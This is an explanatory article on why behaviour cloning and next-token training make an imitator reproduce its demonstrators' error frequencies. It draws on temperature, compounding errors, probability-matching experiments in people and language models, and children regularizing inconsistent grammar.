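# When imitation learning copies demonstrators' error rates instead of their intentions

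## What an imitator copies from its demonstrators

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from a record of people or other systems, called demonstrators, doing it. The approach suits skills that are easier to show than to define, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Unlike a reinforcement learning system, which tries things out and receives a numerical reward when they go well, an imitator has only the record of what its demonstrators did in each situation.

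The most widely used form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did next in a given situation. Language models are first trained this way, with the writers of their training text as the demonstrators. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training shifts those probabilities towards the token the writer used. The model predicts from the writer's text during training but from its own earlier output in use. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formally describes this difference, which matters for long outputs. A model trained only to predict text in this way is called a base model.

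None of this requires the demonstrators to be good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the demonstrator an "expert" but allow the expert to follow any policy, meaning any way of choosing actions, good or bad. Most real demonstrators usually get things right but sometimes slip, and the record includes both their correct actions and their mistakes.

### Why the loss is smallest at the demonstrators' own frequencies

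Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For behaviour cloning and language modelling the usual choice is cross-entropy: take the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did, take minus its logarithm, and average over all the examples. Suppose that demonstrators answer some question with answer y a fraction p(y) of the time, and that the model gives y the probability q(y). The loss on that question is

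L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A model that copies the frequencies exactly, so that q = p, has a loss of −Σ p(y) log p(y). Any other model pays an extra

L(q) − L(p) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The extra loss, −Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)], is never negative. Because log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero. The extra loss is zero only when q equals p for every answer.

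If demonstrators answer a question correctly 80% of the time and give each of four wrong answers 5% of the time, a model that copies these frequencies has a loss of 0.78, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the right answer 98.5% of the time and spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong ones is much more accurate but has a higher loss, 1.13. A model that assigned zero probability to the wrong answers would have an infinite loss, because the demonstrators sometimes give them.

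With several demonstrators, p is the average of their habits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this out for k experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If three demonstrators are right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time, the model that minimises the loss is right 80% of the time. That beats the weakest and cannot beat the best, a limit that Zhang and colleagues prove before showing how chess networks get past it. The argument is an idealisation, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. It also assumes that nothing in the question gives away who is answering. Where the text does carry such clues, the relevant frequencies are those of writers like that one.

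The training objective therefore depends on how often demonstrators give each answer, not on what they were trying to do. Suppose that 60% of writers answer A and 40% answer B. Training on their answers pushes the model towards answering A 60% of the time, whether A or B is correct. A large model may well learn from other text that A is false, but the loss on this question still pushes it towards 60%.

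Finite data creates a second gap, because training sets for mathematics and programming often hold only one worked solution per problem, even when many others would pass. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, point out that two models can give the recorded solution the same probability, and so have the same loss, even if one puts its remaining probability on other correct solutions and the other puts it on wrong ones. They got more correct answers by adding a term for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, than by using cross-entropy alone.

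The best evidence on whether real models behave as the algebra predicts concerns calibration, the property that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. For base models answering in a word or a sentence, the two agreed closely. The paper's explanation is that if a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Tuning by reinforcement learning broke the agreement, as did asking for step-by-step reasoning. Calibration holds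 only on average over many questions, which is a weaker property than matching the demonstrators question by question, so the result supports the argument without fully confirming it.

An imitator also makes mistakes that it didn't copy from anyone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a well-calibrated base model will produce some errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Errors in the training text add to these mistakes, a problem they list under "garbage in, garbage out".

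### Temperature, and two kinds of error

A trained model outputs probabilities, and its user has to choose how to turn them into an answer. One way is to sample from them, so that an option with a probability of 70% comes up 70% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do something similar when guessing which of two lights will come on. The other way is maximizing, which means always choosing the most probable option, known as the mode of the distribution.

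A setting called temperature, T, covers both and everything between. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(z)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options z. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability before rescaling, and as T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the mode. The effect is easiest to follow in odds. At T = 0.5, odds of 16 to 1 between two answers become 256 to 1, and odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 9. The order of the answers never changes. Whichever was ahead gets further ahead.

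Whether that helps depends on which answer was most common. The table compares the earlier question with one where 40% of demonstrators are right and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. The last three columns show how often a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly gives the right answer.

| Question | Demonstrators' answers | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% right; four wrong answers at 5% each | 80% | 98.5% | 100% |
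| Second | 40% right; 60% give one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |

On the first question, the demonstrators' errors are independent. They differ between people or occasions, so no single wrong answer is common. Lowering the temperature removes these errors, an effect known as denoising, and makes the model more reliable than the people it learned from. On the second question, many demonstrators share the same error, so the most common answer is wrong, and at a low temperature the model gives it consistently.

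Denoising works as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if most demonstrators get it wrong. If 30% of demonstrators give the right answer and the rest split over seven wrong answers at 10% each, sampling at T = 0.5 raises the right answer's share to 56%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) draws a similar distinction among a single model's errors, between those that vary from sample to sample and those that recur in every sample because the model lacks the knowledge. Pooling several samples helps with the first kind but does little for the second.

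Both rows of the table treat an answer as a single choice, but language models apply temperature to each token. Near zero, this becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step and may not produce the most probable whole answer. Suppose 60% of answers begin with "the" and split evenly between two endings, while 40% begin with "a" and all end the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, although the most probable answer begins with "a" and has a probability of 40%.

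### Small error rates over long outputs

An error rate that hardly matters in a single answer can ruin a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to s, which is roughly ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

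The effect of temperature compounds in the same way. Given ten questions like the first one in the table, the imitator gets all ten right 11% of the time at T = 1 and 86% of the time at T = 0.5.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the formula to argue that models which write token by token must go wrong in long outputs. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, treat it as a baseline for judging real performance, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant, that failures are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. The independence assumption alone makes a large difference. If 1% of writers got every step wrong and everyone else got every step right, the average error rate would be 1% per step, but 99% of the 100-step outputs would be flawless. Recovery also raises the success rate, because writers can notice and fix their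 mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got a later turn wrong. Larger models showed the effect too, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue an error-filled record with more errors. If so, the model is again copying the frequency of errors, this time from its own earlier output.

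A related problem in robotics is that an imitator that drifts slightly off course reaches situations the demonstrations never covered, where it imitates less well. This is one reason *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task. In older theory, the resulting shortfall relative to the demonstrator could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues show that cross-entropy training can limit this to linear growth if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one set of parameters throughout. They also prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the demonstrator's behavior varies, even if only through occasional slips. Because all these bounds measure performance relative to the demonstrator, a perfect copy would have no shortfall and still make every mistake at the demonstrator's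 rate.

### What a demonstrator intends

So far "right" has stood for what the demonstrators meant to do, which can mean at least three things: the answer they would endorse on reflection, the goal they were pursuing, or the rule they were following. On the first, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes the preferences that someone's behaviour reveals from those they would have if rational and informed. The three meanings usually coincide. Someone who forgets to carry a digit was applying the rule of addition, wanted the correct total, and would accept the correction. But a clerk who applies last year's tax table without a slip follows a rule, fails to charge the correct tax, and on reflection would want the new figure. In what follows, "intended behaviour" means what the demonstrator was trying to do and would accept as correct on reflection.

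On any of these readings, an intention is a standard that behaviour can meet or miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday but stays at home marking exams. An accurate record of where the person was that evening would not contain the intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed the point in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to call this addition with a systematic mistake. But if what people mean is simply whatever they are disposed to answer, then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, we have no grounds for calling it a mistake, because the person is just following some other rule. Philosophers still dispute the sceptical conclusion that Kripke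 drew from this about meaning in general, but the problem for an imitator doesn't depend on that conclusion. The error is shared across one person's answers, so an imitator that took the person's most frequent answer would preserve it.

The mode is only a stand-in for what the demonstrator meant, and it can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. Stewart (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, imagines a person who, when asked what day it is, knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise replies "I don't know". Over some months, each day of the week makes up 10% of the replies and "I don't know" makes up 30%. At T = 0.5, a model of this person replies "I don't know" 56% of the time, so lowering the temperature makes it seem more ignorant than the person was. If the same replies are first grouped so that all seven days count as "knows", the model names a day 84.5% of the time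 at that temperature. Someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer, since the training loss does not determine this.

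## People guessing which light will come on

In a classic psychology experiment, a person predicts on each trial whether a green or a red light will come on. Green comes on at random in 70% of trials and red in 30%, regardless of what came before, and the person usually earns a small sum for each correct prediction. Psychologists have run versions of this task since the 1950s because many people's guesses are puzzling. These people notice that green is more common and then guess it about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching, although they would earn more by guessing green every time.

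If green comes on with probability p, and someone guesses green a fraction c of the time, the share of correct guesses is

cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + c(2p − 1).

When p is above one half, the expected score rises steadily with c, so c = 1 is best and every red guess lowers the score. At p = 0.7, maximizing wins 70% of trials and matching wins 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The loss from matching is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which never exceeds 12.5 percentage points, so a matcher's earnings are only weak evidence that the strategy is wrong.

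Matching probabilities minimises an imitator's cross-entropy loss, but it costs the guesser money. The guesser scores only for correct guesses, so they need to know only which colour comes on more often.

### How common matching is

In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) asked 120 students to guess the colours of marbles. The students learned that 40 random draws from a bag had produced 30 marbles of one colour, say green, and 10 of the other. They then guessed the next 20 draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Among the 102 students with usable data, 46 matched exactly, guessing green as often as they thought it would come up, and only 14 maximized, guessing green every time. Most of the others came closer to matching than to maximizing.

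Afterwards, the students read descriptions of several strategies and ranked them by expected earnings. Fifty ranked maximizing above matching, including 18 of the 46 exact matchers. Matching was not what those 18 intended, since they preferred maximizing on reflection. But the other 28 still favoured matching, so asking people to reflect does not always recover the better strategy.

The same researchers later set out ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red, and hid a dollar coin under one cup in each pair. They chose the cup by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. Koehler and James (2014) report in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, a review of this research, that over 40% of the matchers again picked maximizing as the better strategy once they saw both described. In a follow-up, 53% of participants who compared the two strategies before playing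 maximized on every pair, against 35% of those who played without comparing them. People who did well on a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers were also more likely to maximize.

People can match probabilities even when they make only a few guesses and know the odds. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colours of five cards from a deck of known composition, in which green was the most common of four colours. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other guessed green for all five. Kogler and Kühberger repeated the task in 2007, and Koehler and James report that the share who maximized rose from 15% to 43% when the instructions presented the task as a test of statistical skill and advised people to reconsider their answers.

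Money, feedback and practice also help. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) offered large financial incentives and, after every 50 trials, told participants how well they had done and how well an optimal strategy would have done. They counted people as maximizers if they chose the likelier option at least 50 times in a row. In a 300-trial experiment, 6 of 16 participants did this, and in an 1,800-trial experiment, 8 of 12 did. They took these results as support for rational choice theory, which predicts that people will settle on whatever pays best. Koehler and James were struck by how long it took, given the repeated hints that a better strategy existed. Both readings fit the results, because most people can learn to maximize but many need hundreds of trials.

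### Why people match

Koehler and James think that matching comes to mind first. Someone who hears that a die has seven green faces and three red ones expects about seven greens in ten rolls, and so guesses green seven times. Many people never take the further step of working out that guessing green all ten times would do better.

If this is right, people should match less when they don't think of their guesses as a single series. James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, had one group guess the outcome of the same game ten times and another group guess once at each of ten different games, such as spinning a wheel of fortune or drawing a ball from a bingo cage. Every game had one outcome with a 70% chance and another with a 30% chance, and everyone knew the odds. In the group that repeated one game, 38% of people matched exactly and 44% strictly maximized. In the group that played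 different games, 3% matched exactly and 70% strictly maximized. In another experiment, people matched more after estimating how many of ten rolls would come up each colour than after saying which colour was likelier on a single roll.

A more flattering explanation is that matchers are looking for patterns. If the lights did follow a hidden pattern, someone who found it would guess green on 70% of trials and be right every time. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) gave people a random sequence followed by one with a pattern, and those who had matched in the random half were more likely to find and use the pattern. When other researchers made a sequence look more random by increasing how often it alternated, people chose the more likely option more often.

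The marble experiment directly tested this idea. Half the students saw the 40 draws one by one, and the others heard only the totals, so they had no sequence to search. Similarly, half guessed the new draws one at a time, while the rest just stated how many times they would guess each colour. Matching was about as common in every condition. Koehler and James also point out that people can guess green every time while they watch for a pattern. Searching for patterns may encourage matching when there is a sequence to search, but matching also happens without one.

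In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a 70/30 task to estimate how much each habit lowers performance. By their estimate, 85% of participants searched for patterns, but this had an impact of only 6% on performance. Exploration, meaning trying the less successful option in case there was more to learn, had an impact of 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes had an impact of 13%. These estimates depend on the model, which cannot represent someone who matches deliberately.

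People who rely on recent outcomes can match the odds perfectly without knowing them. In the strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats a guess after a win and switches after a loss. With two lights, this means always guessing whichever came on last. Green comes on 70% of the time, so the player guesses green 70% of the time. A player who goes with the majority of the last three lights guesses green on 78.4% of trials.

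In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) propose that people match because they act on samples from their own beliefs. If someone imagines a single outcome, with a probability equal to how likely they think it is, and acts on it, they will choose each option as often as they believe it occurs. Imagining several outcomes and going with the majority would be more accurate but slower. With beliefs of 70/30, a person wins 58% of trials using one sample and 61.4% using three. If each sample takes more than about 3% as long as the rest of the decision, they win more trials per minute by using only one.

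The sampling account has support outside guessing games. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to estimate its total baking time, their estimates vary about as much as real baking times do, instead of clustering around the best single guess. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, asked people to locate brief flashes and sounds, which could come from the same place or from different places. Of the 110 people whose strategy they could classify, 82 were best fitted by a model in which the person chooses between those two possibilities in proportion to their probabilities, and only 10 by a model in which the person always chooses the likelier one. The account is more convincing for tasks where the most likely answer is hard to work out than for the lights, where anyone who knows that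 green is more common can guess green without sampling.

### Baboons and a third option

Monkeys and rats tend to maximize, which suggests that maximizing doesn't depend on careful thought, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches tend to match. Animals are hard to compare with people because they usually get food rewards and far more trials. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, therefore ran closely comparable experiments on adult humans and Guinea baboons.

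Participants earned money for choosing the correct shape on a screen. One shape paid off on 70% of trials. In one version a single alternative paid off on the other 30%, and in another two alternatives paid off on 15% each. The table classifies people by their last 60 choices. Those in the "in between" column chose the best shape more often than matching predicts but did not maximize. Choosing a 70% option about 84% of the time is like an imitator sampling at T = 0.5.

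| Version | People | Maximizing | In between | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| Three shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 |

Most people maximized with three shapes, but most did not with two, even when they had twice as many trials. The baboons maximized in both versions. Their early choices looked more like matching, but by the midpoint of their much longer experiment they were choosing the best shape more than 95% of the time.

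Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match because they are searching for patterns, and that they give up the search when a third option makes it too laborious. The money at stake doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a further experiment, people who chose wrongly could correct the mistake and still collect the reward. Maximizing no longer earned them more, but they behaved much as before. The baboons did change under that rule, with only 2 of 13 maximizing and most taking to touching the same place on the screen every time. This suggests that maximizing takes some effort for them too.

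These results show that people don't always match when rewards are uncertain. Much of the older evidence comes from the two-option task, which now looks like a special case. But the results don't show that matching is rare in that task, where two-thirds of people were still not maximizing after 480 trials. A search for patterns cannot explain why students who heard only totals matched as much as those who saw the draws. Most people also failed to maximize in Rubinstein's card task, which had four colours, so adding options may help only when people learn the odds through trial and error. Adults also match when nobody pays them for correct guesses, reproducing variable word forms at roughly the rates they hear them.

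An imitator can easily outperform a group of demonstrators if some of them match their guesses to how often each light comes on. Suppose the green light comes on in 70% of trials and another light in the rest. Half the demonstrators guess green 70% of the time, and the other half always guess green. Together they guess green 85% of the time and win 64% of trials. An imitator sampling at temperature 1 reproduces both rates, but at a temperature near zero it always guesses green and wins 70% of trials, as the best demonstrators do.

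### What language models do with known odds

When language models know the odds, they mostly maximize. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a game in which a coin lay hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. Players could see how many boxes were each colour, in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1, and bet on the colour of the box with the coin. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 picked the more common colour almost every time at every ratio. People did so less reliably, especially at 6:4. But they were better at adjusting their bets, staking much more as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed less.

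Maximizing, or always choosing the likelier colour, is the right strategy in that game, but models also do it when the instructions call for something else. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and otherwise to choose another. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with the roughly 166 expected if it had followed the instruction.

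Temperature made little difference to the models that most consistently chose one letter. Foster ran three open-weight models without reasoning at temperatures from 0.25 up to 2, stopping earlier if too many replies became invalid. Gemma 4 31B chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its replies at unequal odds, so it must have put nearly all its probability on that letter before sampling. Raising the temperature made Qwen3.8 27B less extreme, but did not bring any of the three models to the stated probabilities.

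Some models came closer to the right frequencies when they could see their previous choices, though not by choosing at random. In 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions with a target of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times. Independent random choices would do that in about 12 of the 48. This resembles the students who expected seven greens in ten rolls and guessed green seven times.

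### Repeated choices and games against an opponent

Models that have to learn the odds from experience can look more like matchers. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the models saw what both options had paid. In one task, option B paid 9 points on half the trials, and option A paid 6 on the other half. B was better on average, and people chose it 65% of the time. The models chose it 50% and 51% of the time in a chat format, where the results stayed in the conversation. That is about as often as B had the higher payoff.

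The models got these rates by choosing whichever option had just paid more. In the chat format, both always did this, while people did it on 58% of trials. Horowitz and Plonsky also found that temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2 gave nearly the same results. That makes sense if the previous payoffs almost completely determined each choice, because temperature would then have little effect. The overall frequencies looked like matching, but they came from the sequence of outcomes rather than random sampling.

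Mixing choices can be the best strategy against an opponent, though not when guessing a light. In matching pennies, one player wins more when the two choices match and the other wins more when they differ, so each can exploit a predictable opponent. Foster used a version in which the matching player chose Top or Bottom, and raised that player's prize for matching with Top. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the matching player should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent's prizes have not changed and any other frequency would let the opponent gain by favouring one side.

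When the prize was eight times its base value and the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the original experiment, published in 2001, people chose Top 96% of the time. The models' reasoning often included the correct solution. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read closely, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single choice. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and went on, "But since I have to pick one".

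### Telling matching from mere randomness

A model that guesses green on 70% of tries may have learned that green comes up 70% of the time, or it may lean towards the first colour in the prompt, with sampling adding some variety. Changing the odds to 90/10 would separate the two cases, since a model that matches the odds should move to 90% and one that only leans should stay near 70%. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the third open-weight model in Foster's study, fails this kind of check. When told to choose a named letter with 1% probability and answering without reasoning, it still chose that letter in 56% of replies.

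Averaging over prompts can also make a model appear to mix its choices. When the two matches in Foster's game had equal prizes, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts, Gemma 4 chose Top half the time, as equilibrium requires. The other five models did almost the same.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, devised a test for whether variation in a model's answers comes from sampling. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They then simulated ten flips of a coin whose bias matched the prediction, showed the model the result, and repeated the process. A model that always answers with the proportion it has just seen eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails, and the starting number affects which. A model that samples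 from stable beliefs ends up with the same spread of answers wherever it starts.

At T = 1, GPT-4o mini behaved like the first kind of model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B behaved like the second. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all the models appeared to sample, so the pattern depends on the task as well as the model. The test is better at ruling out sampling than at confirming it, because the results of a model that always moved the observed proportion slightly towards 50% would also stop depending on the starting point, even though the model chose nothing at random.

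Models struggle even when asked only to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. They trace the failure to the model's probabilities before sampling. The language of the prompt also matters. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 made nearly even random choices when prompted in English but always gave the same answer in Chinese.

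All of these models were trained further after learning to predict text, so their behaviour is not evidence against the argument that a pure imitator matches its demonstrators. An assistant answering a direct question also has no record of people's guesses to continue. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that models fail to choose options as often as their own probability estimates imply, though the strongest can do so when given random numbers to work from.

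Foster's results agree. When the models had access to a random number generator, the average gap between how often they chose each option and the stated probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, however, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the generator. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize for one match was larger. An opponent who had studied the choices of Gemma 4, or of three of the other models, could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

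## Children who outdo the people they learn from

People who learn a language as adults often keep making grammatical mistakes, even after years of daily use. Many of these mistakes are inconsistent. A speaker might mark the past tense in one sentence and leave it out of the next. Young children whose parents speak this way usually settle on one form and use it almost all the time, which linguists call regularization. An imitator sampling at temperature 1 would instead use each form as often as the parents do. If the parents' most common form is the correct one, a child who regularizes makes fewer mistakes than they do.

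### Simon and his parents

The best-known case is a deaf boy whom researchers call Simon. He learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents, who had both learned it after the age of 15. *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) tested him at age seven on how signs change form to express meaning, and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

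An ASL verb of motion combines several meaningful parts, called morphemes. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that Simon's parents produced these correctly about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90% of the time. He did as well as the children of native signers on most morphemes, but not on classifiers, which are handshapes that stand for kinds of object. *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005) notes that he did not fully regularize classifiers, perhaps because the system is so complex that even children of native signers learn it late. He still used them more consistently than his parents did.

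Being more consistent did not always make Simon more correct. For vehicles, his parents most often used a handshape that is not typical of ASL, and Simon used it all the time. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, cite this as evidence that he was regularizing his parents' signing rather than learning ASL from someone else. An imitator at low temperature does the same with an error its demonstrators share. The same paper describes children of immigrants in Stockholm who learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. The children spoke more consistently than the adults, but their everyday speech still differed from that of native speakers.

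A child can pick out the correct form even when it is uncommon. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) describes a deaf girl, Sarah, who learned ASL entirely from her hearing mother. The mother produced the required motion morphemes only about 15% of the time, but her errors varied widely. At age ten, Sarah produced the morphemes 76% of the time.

### Invented languages with inconsistent grammar

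Hudson Kam and Newport tested regularization under controlled conditions by teaching people a small invented language. Participants watched scenes with toys and heard a sentence describing each scene. Everything in the language was regular except its determiners, short words that worked like "the" but came after the noun. In the 2005 study, different groups of adults heard determiners after 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of nouns, distributed at random. When the adults later described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them.

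The researchers also taught a smaller version of the language to children, most of them five to seven years old. In the 2009 study, they added versions in which other determiners replaced the main one in the remaining 40% of cases. The table shows how many people followed a fixed pattern with at most one exception. The participants in the first and fourth rows seem to be the same as in the 2005 study, because the counts are identical.

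| Learners and what they heard | People | Always the main determiner | Never a determiner | Another fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children: 60% main, 40% none | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Children: 60% main, two others at 20% | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Children: 60% main, four others at 10% | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adults: 60% main, 40% none | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adults: 60% main, two others at 20% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
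| Adults: 60% main, four others at 10% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Nineteen of the 22 children followed a fixed pattern, compared with two of the 12 adults. But just as many children never used a determiner as always used the main one. The vocabulary lessons may explain this, because they presented every noun without a determiner. Counting those lessons, only 35% of the nouns in the first version had one. Because the children who always used determiners and those who never did offset each other, the children's average use in the 2005 study did not differ significantly from the adults'.

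Austin and colleagues removed this complication by putting a determiner after every noun, and they also made the language easier to learn. They tested three inconsistent versions of it on groups of 8 to 16 people. The last column of the table shows how often an imitator would use the main determiner if it had learned the frequencies perfectly and sampled at T = 0.4.

| Other determiners | Main one, as heard | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults | Imitator at T = 0.4 |
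|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 33% | 67% | 86% | not tested | 67% | 85% |
| One at 40% | 60% | 73% | 60% | 63% | 73% |
| One at 20%, ten at 4% | 40% | 81% | 49% | 45% | 83% |

The youngest children's averages are very close to the last column, but individual children did not behave like samplers at a single temperature. On the last day of the first version, 11 of the 15 used the main determiner every time or all but once, and the average combines them with others who still varied. By age seven or eight, children behaved much more like adults.

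The third version of the experiment shows that young children can regularize a form that isn't in the majority. When a determiner they heard 40% of the time was the most common one, they used it 81% of the time. When another determiner was more common, they used it only about 27% of the time. Lowering a model's sampling temperature also makes the most common option more frequent, even if that option isn't in the majority.

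### Why scattered alternatives make adults regularize

Adults regularize too if there are many alternatives and each is rare enough. In Hudson Kam and Newport's 2009 study, five groups of 12 adults heard the main determiner 60% of the time. In the remaining cases, one group heard no determiner and the other four heard 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternatives. Adults used the main form more often as the number of alternatives increased. With 16 alternatives, each heard 2.5% of the time, they used it in almost 90% of cases.

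Arithmetic could explain some of this, because even a slight preference for common forms quickly removes very rare ones. At T = 0.67, an imitator shown one form 60% of the time would use it 65% of the time if the other 40% were a single alternative, but 88% of the time if the other 40% were split evenly among 16 alternatives, even though its preference would be the same in both cases.

Hudson Kam and Newport instead emphasize memory. Someone who has heard a determiner only a few times, in unpredictable places, may struggle to recall it and use the common one instead. To test whether rarity alone was the cause, they taught 11 adults the same 16 rare determiners, but always paired each with a particular noun. These adults mostly used the rare forms correctly, presumably because they could recall each determiner from its noun.

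At T = 0.67, the adults who learned Austin and colleagues' 12-determiner language should have used the main form 60% of the time, but they used it only 45% of the time. Austin and colleagues point out that this form was less common than the one in the 2009 study and had a stronger competing form. Their language also had only five nouns instead of 36, which may have left adults with more free memory. Scattered alternatives can therefore make adults more likely to regularize, much as a third option does in prediction tasks, but they don't always.

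### Memory, speech and a preference for rules

Young children may regularize more than adults because simpler variation is enough to overload their memory, but the evidence is mixed. In the studies Austin and colleagues review, attempts to limit adults' memory sometimes made them regularize more and sometimes made no difference. Young children can also remember an infrequent form. In a version of the language where each noun always took the same determiner, they used the less common one correctly with 81% of its nouns by the last day.

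Children may know more forms than they use. Five- and six-year-olds who rated sentences from the 60/40 language liked both determiners better than ones they had never heard. But in the 12-determiner language, they rated the second most common form no better than an unfamiliar one. Only eight young children completed that test, and children find such ratings difficult.

This suggests that speaking is part of the problem, since it requires the child to find a word and hold back a more familiar one. But regularization would still matter if it affected only speech, because a child who learned from these children would hear the regularized language.

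Some linguists think children expect grammar to follow rules. Three of the 30 children in the 2009 study, including one who heard the main determiner every time, made up their own rules, such as using determiners only after objects. But children also invent patterns, such as left-middle-right, when guessing which of three lights will come on, so the tendency may not be specific to language.

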